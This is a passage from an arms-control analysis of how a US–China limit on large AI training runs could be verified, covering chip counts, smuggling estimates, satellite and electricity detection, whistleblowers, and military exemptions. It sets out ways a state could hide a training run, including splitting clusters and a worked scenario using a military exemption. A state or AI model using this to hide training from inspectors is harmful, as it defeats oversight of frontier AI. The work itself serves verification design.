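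Chinese developers use a mix of rented and owned chips. The start-ups look more like OpenAI and Anthropic, which also began by renting and now want some capacity of their own. Alibaba looks more like Google, with both a cloud business and an AI lab.

Job advertisements can show what a company plans to do, but not how many chips it has. Wu and colleagues also found no mention of foreign clouds in them, although other sources have reported several offshore rentals. A company with a cloud contract in Malaysia or Japan may not need to hire anyone to manage it, or may not want to mention it.

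The postings also give some clues about which chips developers use for training. ByteDance wanted an engineer to improve how its models run on Nvidia chips, and for another job it preferred applicants who knew Chinese chips. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-Image, an image model with 16 billion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips. The company's largest model probably has 10 to 100 times as many parameters. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese developers often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first training stage of a large model. If so, the location and ownership of China's Nvidia chips matter most for now.

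### DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers

DeepSeek provides the best evidence that Chinese developers train on their own clusters. In February 2026, a senior American official said that it had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. The job advertisement makes the claim plausible, but it comes from one unnamed official whose government was accusing the company of benefiting from an export violation.

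DeepSeek is also building a much larger site in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) puts its first known order at 160,000 or more Ascend 950DT chips, intended for running models rather than training them. Huawei rates the chip at about half the H100's peak speed, so the cluster would be equivalent to around 80,000 H100s. If DeepSeek used the cluster for training instead, and the network was fast enough, it could complete a training run at the threshold in about five weeks.

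DeepSeek may well want to train on Huawei chips eventually. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

Few figures are available for the other Chinese developers. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (then better known as Zhipu) combined. Since Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, the two together probably spent less than $680 million. At $2 an hour, that would be enough to rent fewer than 39,000 H100s for the year. A single 90-day training run at the threshold would use most of those chips.

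Huawei and Alibaba also make chips, but sales figures don't show who uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Huawei has supplied 1.25 million of its Ascend 910B and 910C chips, equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Huawei itself sells cloud services and trains models, so it may use some of the chips for each.

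| Developer | Signs of renting | Signs of owning | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Unclear | A data centre in Inner Mongolia, and possibly Blackwell chips there (February 2026) | 160,000 Huawei chips planned (September 2026) |
| Alibaba | Chips in Southeast Asia | Its own data centres, partly rented to others | About 470,000 of its own chips sold; their users are not identified |
| ByteDance | Chips in Southeast Asia, including from Oracle | Its own data centres, partly rented to others | No estimate by company |
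| Moonshot | Chinese and foreign clouds | Hiring staff to procure data centres (June 2026) | No estimate by company |
| MiniMax and Z.ai | Spending on computing in 2025, probably mostly rental | MiniMax was hiring people to build data centres (June 2026) | Probably under 39,000 H100-equivalents together (2025) |
| Huawei | Unclear | Makes its own chips and has a cloud business | About 700,000 H100-equivalents supplied to all users |

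Other Chinese companies can also train large models. Wu and colleagues point out that Meituan, best known for food delivery, has developed a model with 560 billion parameters. Meituan would not appear on a list of AI laboratories, so a Chinese declaration would also have to cover ordinary companies with enough chips.

### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk added up chips from four sources and estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation by Nick Corvino, based on how much computing Chinese models need, gave nearly the same total.

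| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Would a customer record exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Only if the owner rents them out |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Only if the owner rents them out, and it would have reason to hide the record |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Only if the owner rents them out |
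| Reached remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Usually, with a foreign provider |

The smuggling figure could easily be too low. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of a single smuggling case, which involved executives at the server company Supermicro.

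An official Chinese figure can partly check the estimate of chips inside the country. According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the government measured 16-bit operations, as is common, or about 800,000 if it measured 8-bit operations. The first three rows of the table add up to the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s.

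ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the foreign chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. The same reader disagreed, and the objection seems right for a run entirely at one foreign site. The chips there need to communicate quickly with one another, but engineers in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a reply to their instructions. Distance would matter far more if the developer tried to split one run between chips in Malaysia and China. Restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

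### State ownership and state use

Some of the confusion about China comes from how researchers label chips. Epoch AI's "China" ownership category covers chips sold to companies based in mainland China. The label does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips. The category includes both chips that Alibaba rents to Moonshot and chips that Alibaba uses to train its own models.

Even when the state owns a cluster, others may be using it. China's three big state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, all sell cloud services. China Mobile said in 2024 that its new centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, could perform 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly as many as 6,700 H100s. Renting out the centre creates customer records, as it would for a private provider. A training run at the threshold would occupy the whole centre for about 14 months.

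Telecom companies also train models. China Telecom has developed a series called TeleChat, and when it trains these models on its own chips, the cluster is in-house even though the state owns the company.

Local governments have also built computing centres, often to serve nearby companies and universities. Wuhan opened one in 2021 with Huawei chips equal in speed to about 100 H100s. A centre of that size is far too small for a training run at the threshold.

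Examples of the state using computers itself, with no customer involved, are easier to find at government laboratories. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, built a machine with 4,096 Huawei chips and used half of them in 2021 to train the language model PanGu-α. The whole machine was about as fast as 1,000 H100s, so it would take nearly eight years to complete a training run at the threshold. These examples are several years old, and newer state clusters may be much larger.

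State bodies also use chips that private companies own, as Shenzhen University did through Amazon. Some may also have servers for running models they buy. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own equipment, and Wu and colleagues found job postings that named government institutions and state-owned companies as target clients. Those servers could be clusters that the customers own and no cloud provider knows about, though most are probably too small for frontier training.

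The United States also has state-run clusters, including the large ones at its national laboratories. The two countries therefore differ only in degree, and the published figures are too limited to show by how much.

### How coverage compares

Customer records would have covered about half of the five American developers' capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) has no matching figure for Chinese developers because it so far covers only the largest American ones. ChinaTalk's totals allow only a rough comparison, since they cover all Chinese users, not just leading developers.

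Suppose foreign providers have records for all the chips that Chinese customers use abroad. This is generous, since some of those chips are in clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves. China's coverage then depends on how many of the chips inside the country their owners rent out:

| Share of chips inside China that owners rent out | Coverage with offshore rentals | Coverage if the offshore rentals end |
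|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0% |
| 30% | 55% | 30% |
| 50% | 68% | 50% |

China's coverage could therefore have been lower or higher than the one-half figure for the United States, so the figures don't support a confident claim that cloud records would expose American training more than Chinese training. They show how much China's coverage depends on offshore rentals, which Washington's November rule may end.

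Coverage in the two countries may now be moving in opposite directions. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. Anthropic may be growing even faster. If rented capacity in the American table quadruples in 2026 while in-house capacity triples, the rented share will rise from 50% to 57%. But in-house capacity will also grow, from about 3.1 million to 9.2 million H100-equivalents, leaving far more room for a secret run. In China, export controls and the start-ups' building plans both push towards ownership, though a larger domestic cloud industry could partly offset this.

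Two missing figures would most help settle the comparison. The first is the share of their chips that Alibaba and ByteDance rent to customers rather than use for their own models, which would largely determine China's coverage at home. The second is the size of the largest cluster in China that its owner uses rather than rents out. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would be large enough on its own for a training run at the threshold.

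## Whether undeclared clusters could be found

The press reported DeepSeek's plans for Inner Mongolia before Huawei had delivered the chips, but a government that wanted a secret cluster would choose a project less likely to attract attention. A duty to declare clusters therefore closes the gap in cloud records only if each state expects the other to notice an undeclared cluster.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work of verifying an AI agreement into three jobs: watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can watch a known chip about as well in a small building as in a large one, but they may never learn that a small building contains chips.

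The reference run needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days. A cluster of that size would draw about 38 megawatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips.

### Satellite and thermal images

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large cluster needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI looks for this equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the cooling stands out because a large cluster can fit in a small building, and small buildings rarely have cooling towers. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts but only about 2,000 square metres of building. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

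Their main evidence on detection rates comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The reference cluster is almost four times the size at which the program began to fail, so the program would probably detect an ordinary cluster of that size.

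That is only one test, and four small sites are too few to determine the limit precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. False alarms also matter when the search covers a whole country. If a country had a million commercial buildings and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand (both figures are invented), analysts would have to rule out 1,000 false alarms while looking for perhaps one hidden cluster.

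Thermal images could help find some undeclared clusters. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that showed activity in the cooling systems and substations at a site in Rockdale, Texas. But SatVu already knew where to point its satellite. The site was also a bitcoin mine, and heat shows that a lot of equipment is running but not what kind it is.

Outside researchers have mostly used satellites to confirm sites they had already heard about. Epoch AI, for example, usually starts with news reports, permits and company documents. Its *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites by August 2026. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites Epoch AI had identified when they wrote held 15% of the world's AI computing power, though the project had looked only for large ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's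 warning that it will miss some obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 83,000 H100s, so the reference cluster is easily small enough for this kind of search to miss.

Satellites are more useful once someone has a tip. Large data centres take months or years to build, and archived images can show when the land was cleared and when the roof went on. Inspectors could compare those dates with the host government's explanation of the building, then ask to visit.

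All these results come from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they don't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000, a range that includes the reference cluster.

### Electricity records

A training cluster draws power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst with a utility's records could look for customers whose demand hardly changes.

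Many innocent customers fit that description too. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories all run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, about 270 times what the reference cluster needs. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses some in China. Scher and Thiergart, who put the number at about 500, doubt that electricity use could reliably reveal secret data centres.

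Access to grid data is also a problem, because China's main grid companies belong to the state and Beijing would be supplying the evidence against itself. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could obtain the data through espionage, which might at least give it figures that nobody had prepared for inspectors. They also cite research in economics that compared China's electricity use with its official growth figures to see whether the government was exaggerating. That method can reveal a large discrepancy in national statistics, but 38 megawatts would be too small to detect.

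### A worked example: counting China's chips

Chip accounting compares a country's declaration with an estimate of all the chips it has acquired.

The example uses estimates for China through the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies legally bought or made chips equivalent to 1.12 million H100s, as Koopmanschap and Barten report. Epoch AI counts smuggled chips separately, and the table uses the median and both ends of the 90% range from that estimate. The example assumes that China declares 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is an invented figure.

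| H100-equivalents | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1,120,000 | 1,120,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Smuggled | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Total | 1,410,000 | 1,780,000 | 2,720,000 |
| Declared | 1,700,000 | 1,700,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Unexplained | −290,000 | 80,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Reference clusters that would fit | 0 | 2 | 31 |

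Under the middle estimate, 80,000 H100-equivalents would be missing, but inspectors could hardly accuse China on that basis because the same evidence is consistent with a million missing chips, or with a declaration larger than the estimated stock. The range is 1.31 million H100-equivalents wide, about 41 times the 32,000 chips in the reference run. To notice that 32,000 were missing, inspectors would have to know the total to within 1.8%.

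Even this overstates how well the method works, because the first row treats the count of legal and Chinese-made chips as exact. ChinaTalk's figures for the same two categories add up to about 1.36 million. The dates may not match exactly, but the two totals differ by 240,000 chips, more than seven reference clusters' worth.

Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount smuggled in two ways. The first starts with indictments and investigative reporting, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. The researchers discount these allegations for error, then scale them up to account for undetected smuggling. They assume that about a quarter of all smuggling came to light, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but they consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible (a note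 in the same report gives 60% as the upper limit). A 10% detection rate implies a total eight times as large as an 80% rate does.

The second method starts with sellers in China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and sellers have to advertise to some extent. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle, then adds chips that probably bypassed these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The similarity is encouraging, but both ranges run from about 200,000 to well over a million.

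Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. The gap at this one company is about 50,000 chips, mostly Blackwells. They equal about 111,000 H100s, enough for three reference clusters. Nobody has shown publicly that these chips went to China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

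Public trade records reveal much less. The American research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million. At $25,000 each, that is roughly 540 chips, or less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

A worldwide count leaves a similar gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, but that about a million would still be unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is 31 times the size of the reference cluster. Epoch AI's ownership data also doesn't show where the chips are.

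An agreement would give inspectors better evidence than these researchers had. Nvidia could open its sales records, and if China listed its smuggled chips by serial number, Nvidia could match them to the original sales. Baker and colleagues also propose collecting documents from companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment, which would give inspectors a second count. A chip registry could stop the hidden stock from growing, so inspectors would mainly have to find chips that existed when the agreement began.

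But Beijing might leave smuggled chips off its list even if it had no plans for a forbidden training run. The serial numbers would help American prosecutors find the suppliers, and the chips' owners might lose future supplies. Inspectors could then find undeclared clusters whose owners were hiding from the Commerce Department. To get a complete list, Washington might have to promise an amnesty, which would be awkward while it is prosecuting people for smuggling chips.

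### Whistleblowers and interviews

Even a secret cluster needs electricians, network engineers and people to replace broken chips, and one of them might reveal it. It is very hard to measure how often workers expose secret projects, because projects that nobody exposes don't appear in the data.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines 30 people drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% acted for apparently moral reasons, only 13% reported anonymously, and four received death threats. Because all 30 had spoken out, the sample can't show how many of their colleagues knew the same facts and kept quiet.

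A larger project is probably much more likely to be reported. If each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that someone does is 22% for a group of 50 and 92% for a group of 500. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't. A government would also choose people it trusted, and in China the legal duty to help with intelligence work would further discourage them from reporting.

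Rewards might make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. A technician at a secret Chinese cluster would probably care more about getting their family out of the country than about money. MIRI's draft treaty suggests that people who work on a secret project may themselves become frightened of superintelligence, which would give them another motive to report it.

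Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews because a state might stop its employees from contacting inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests also interviewing people close to the researchers, and recommends funding work on lie detection so that inspectors can rely more on the answers. Inspectors could also keep track of where leading AI researchers work and ask about any who disappear from view, though they would be less likely to notice the disappearance of less prominent workers, such as electricians.

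### National intelligence

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed in August 2026 that US intelligence agencies build their own means of monitoring foreign computing power. The agencies would use intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and accounts of the chip supply chain. IFP compares this with the way American agencies track nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

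It gives two reasons. The first is that monitoring devices in declared data centres are of little use unless each side is confident the other has no large undeclared ones. The second is that governments might need an agreement before the devices are ready. IFP thinks barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, and calls even that optimistic. Until the field is more developed, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the verification.

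How well agencies could find undeclared clusters is mostly secret. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI projects will probably be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint. Agencies would probably begin with the people and organisations most likely to break the rules, and might look for unusual hiring or payments for chips.

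The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate, quoted in a comment under the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that American agencies are competent too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) similarly reports that the group thinks the two governments could track down about 98.5% of existing chips.

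Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% is about 20,000 and 1.4% is about 283,000. Most of that range is enough for the reference run, and the upper end is enough for eight at once. The same percentages would mean many more chips in a few years. The estimate comes from a model, and the group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain quite uncertain.

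The AI Futures Project can accept this leak because it is mainly worried about a secret project overtaking everyone else, and it calculates that a project with so little computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The reference agreement is stricter, since a single undeclared run breaches it.

Nuclear inspectors have a more demanding standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, a figure taken from IAEA modelling standards. That figure is a target for designing inspections. The share of secret programmes the IAEA has actually found is unknown, because nobody knows how many there have been.

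Intelligence agencies can also report things that don't exist. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies wrongly concluded that the country had chemical and biological weapons. An AI agreement could collapse if an agency similarly mistook a warehouse with a lot of cooling equipment for an undeclared cluster, so the agreement would need a quick way to inspect suspected sites.

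### Smaller runs and smaller clusters

The reference threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high to cover some leading models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, may have needed only about a sixth of that for its first training stage. A state could train such a model in secret without breaking the reference agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the problem to grow, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.

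| Threshold (operations) | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | Share of China's estimated chips | Likely cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 38 MW | 1.8% | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3.8 MW | 0.18% | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.4 MW | 0.018% | Equipment common on ordinary commercial buildings |

Clymer's program would probably have missed the clusters in the lower two rows. Inspectors would also have far more candidates to check, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Chip accounting stops being workable much sooner as the threshold falls. For a threshold of 10²⁵, inspectors would need to know China's chip total to within about 0.2%, but Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone spans more than a factor of five.

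Training for longer has the same effect as a lower threshold, because a smaller cluster can then complete the run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that seems reliably detectable by satellite, could complete the reference run in 290 days. Newer chips make clusters harder to find because they need less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year, which would bring the 38-megawatt cluster down to 10 megawatts in about three years.

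Spreading a run across several sites also makes each site smaller. If this adds 30% to the cost, as Scher and Thiergart assume, the reference run would need about 42,000 chips. Each of ten sites would then hold 4,200 chips and draw about 5 megawatts, and satellites might well miss sites of that size.

Splitting a cluster across several sites would help a cheating state hide it from satellites, but could make the whole project easier to expose by some other methods. Chip accountants would have a slightly easier job because they would be looking for 42,000 missing chips instead of 32,000. More sites also mean more people and more chances for something to go wrong. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding each site, independent of the others, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten. Finding one could then lead them to the others through shared suppliers or staff.

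### Could the two countries find each other's clusters equally well?

IFP's proposal would improve only American intelligence. Beijing would still have to decide whether its own agencies could find a secret cluster in Nevada.

The United States has an advantage in counting chips because American companies designed many of the chips in China. Washington can demand those companies' sales records, while Beijing would need an agreement to see them. China also has fewer chips to count. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the five largest American cloud and technology companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Some of that computing power is abroad, but if Beijing had to account for all of it, 32,000 missing chips would be about 0.2% of the total.

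Outside estimates of Google's chips are far from that precise. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Google designed for itself are equivalent to 3.1 to 4.5 million H100s. That range of 1.4 million is slightly wider than the range for all smuggling to China. Google knows the true number and would have to provide it for an American declaration, but Beijing would want to check it against TSMC's production records.

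China can probably find American clusters through public sources more easily than the United States can find Chinese ones. American developers need building permits and grid connections, and residents complain to local newspapers. But an American report described by AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence and intelligence technology, counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Announced sites may never open, and public sources wouldn't list classified sites in either country.

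Espionage may also give China an advantage in finding undeclared clusters. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that circulated in the Trump White House in 2025 and found all the new American AI data centres vulnerable. If Chinese intelligence can get inside known sites, it might learn about secret ones from the same companies and contractors. However, the report concerns weak security at known sites and doesn't show that China could find an unknown one.

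These advantages differ enough that they don't obviously cancel out. The United States might be better at noticing missing chips, and China at hearing about a suspicious building. Both have reconnaissance satellites, and an agreement could protect their use. Wasil and colleagues suggest following the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's means of observation. A similar promise would keep large sites in both countries visible to satellites, but a building housing a cluster of 3,200 chips would still look much like a hospital.

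## Whether military clusters could be included

Armed forces and intelligence agencies might refuse to declare some of their clusters even if they had no plans for a forbidden run. Daley doesn't say whether the duties in the reference agreement would apply to the military. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even this work.

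### What is known about military computing

At least one American machine built for weapons work is large enough for the reference run. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. It has 44,544 AMD chips, each with about the same peak speed as an H100. At 40% of peak speed, the machine could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 66 days. It was designed for physics simulations and might train AI less efficiently, but even at 20% the run would take just over four months. A run five times larger would take most of a year at 40%. No public evidence suggests that the laboratory has tried either run.

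Venado, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that runs OpenAI's models for classified work, has only 2,560 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, so it would take about three years to complete the reference run.

Much less is public about the classified services that commercial clouds sell. Amazon has run a cloud region for top-secret American government work since 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle have competing services. None of the four companies publishes how many AI chips its services contain. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, or 34 clusters of the size needed for the reference run. But the figure covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and Amazon did not say how much capacity would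 go to each.

For China, the evidence comes mostly from purchase notices. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu searched the Chinese military's public purchase records for 2020 and could identify only 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs. A later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), looked at AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts reported no state ownership, so the Chinese military buys a good deal from civilian firms. The notices can't show how much computing power the military has, because it can keep sensitive purchases out of them.

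Nobody appears to have publicly identified a Chinese military cluster large enough for the reference run, which could mean that China has none or that it has kept one secret. Cost would not be much of an obstacle for either country, because the run's 69 million chip-hours, at $2 each, would cost about $138 million, a tiny part of either the US or the Chinese defence budget.

### Civilian and military work on the same chips

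Whether El Capitan stays on the American list depends on how an exemption is worded. The supercomputer is at Lawrence Livermore, which belongs to the Energy Department, a civilian agency, so an exemption for the armed forces would not remove it. An exemption for national security would.

The same problem arises in China. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, designed the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which was installed at a national centre in Guangzhou that serves civilian scientists. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, four of them national centres, because it believed they were helping to build computers for the military.

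Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking only whether a training run had stayed below the threshold might also learn which sites support national-security work and how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

Classified contracts are a further problem for checks based on customer records. If the CIA rents chips from Amazon, Amazon has a record of it, but American law would prevent the company from showing that record to a foreign inspector. This secrecy could also make commercial clusters harder to check. In an earlier example, a provider's invoices left 76 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for the reference run. If the provider could attribute those hours to a classified customer, inspectors would have to stop asking about them.

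### How existing AI law treats defence

Lawmakers have mostly exempted military AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. It does cover systems that also have a civilian use. The act's extra rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations apply to developers that put a model on the European market, so a defence ministry that trained a model and kept it for itself would have nothing to report.

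The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in the same year. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these still comply with international law. The United States signed it in September 2024, but China took no part in the negotiations. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that the army trains for its own use.

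These exemptions would do more damage in an agreement between rivals. The AI Act mainly protects people in Europe from harmful products, and it can do that reasonably well without covering military systems. The reference agreement is meant to provide early warning, and each government probably most wants to know about its rival's military projects.

Negotiators have at least four ways to handle military clusters.

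### Full exemption

Under a full exemption, neither country would have to declare military clusters or let inspectors see them. Suppose that State B, which has 500,000 H100s, wants to complete a forbidden run:

1. A developer tests its code on a declared cluster and keeps each test well below the threshold.
2. The defence ministry takes over a hall containing 40,000 of the developer's chips and removes it from the declared list.
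3. The developer's engineers train the model there for 72 days.
4. The ministry returns the hall, and the developer takes the finished model away. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 could fit on a single hard disk.

Every document State B gave the secretariat would be accurate. If the exemption covered only clusters, the run would still be a breach, but inspectors could not see it. If the exemption also covered military training runs, State B could argue that it had broken no rule.

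The exemption would also undermine the search for other hidden clusters. State B could explain a shortfall of 40,000 chips in its declaration by saying that the army has them, when the shortfall would otherwise be a reason for suspicion.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests, but seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. According to Daley, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, and then carried out more than a thousand of them. The treaty still reduced radioactive fallout. A limit on AI training that left out military clusters would have no comparable benefit, because a model is equally capable wherever its developer trains it.

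### Exemption up to a capped capacity

A cap would let each military keep a limited number of chips off the list. With 5,000 H100-equivalents, the reference run would take 579 days, probably too long to be worthwhile. The cap would have to apply to each country's total, since 20 linked sites with 5,000 each could finish the run in about a month.

Many military uses would fit under such a cap. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. A model that recognises vehicles in drone footage, for example, needs far less training than a frontier language model.

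El Capitan alone would be almost nine times as large as the cap allows. The United States would have to declare it or ask for a cap of about 45,000 chips, which would be enough to carry out the reference run. If negotiators lowered the threshold, they would also have to lower the cap. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for example, 5,000 chips could finish a run of that size in 58 days.

Inspectors would find it hard to check that a country was keeping to the cap, because they could not enter the exempt sites to count chips. If a country had 500,000 chips and a cap of 5,000, chip accounting would have to be accurate to within 1%, and current estimates for China are far less accurate than that.

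### Declaration of capacity but not of use

Each government could instead declare how many chips its military has and where they are, without revealing what the chips are used for. The United States and Russia accepted a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

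Inspectors could likewise count racks in a military data centre while the computers' screens were off. The national total would then include military chips, so State B could no longer account for missing chips by saying the army had them. The agreement could also reveal the transfer in step 2 by requiring notice before a cluster changed hands. Updates every 90 days would not be enough, because State B could finish its 72-day run before the next one was due.

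But a list of chips doesn't show how they are used, and the 40,000 on the military list could complete about five reference runs a year. This option therefore limits how much secret training is possible but gives no warning of any particular run. The governments would also give away some military information, which would do little harm for El Capitan, whose size is already public, but more for the top-secret cloud regions.

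### Managed access on suspicion

The reference agreement already provides for managed access. If this were applied to military sites, they could operate without routine checks until the secretariat had evidence of a forbidden run.

The closest precedent is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can ask for an inspection of any site in another member country, including a military base. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

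Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, and they then have up to 84 hours to inspect. Meanwhile, the host must track vehicles leaving the site, and the inspectors can check them. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

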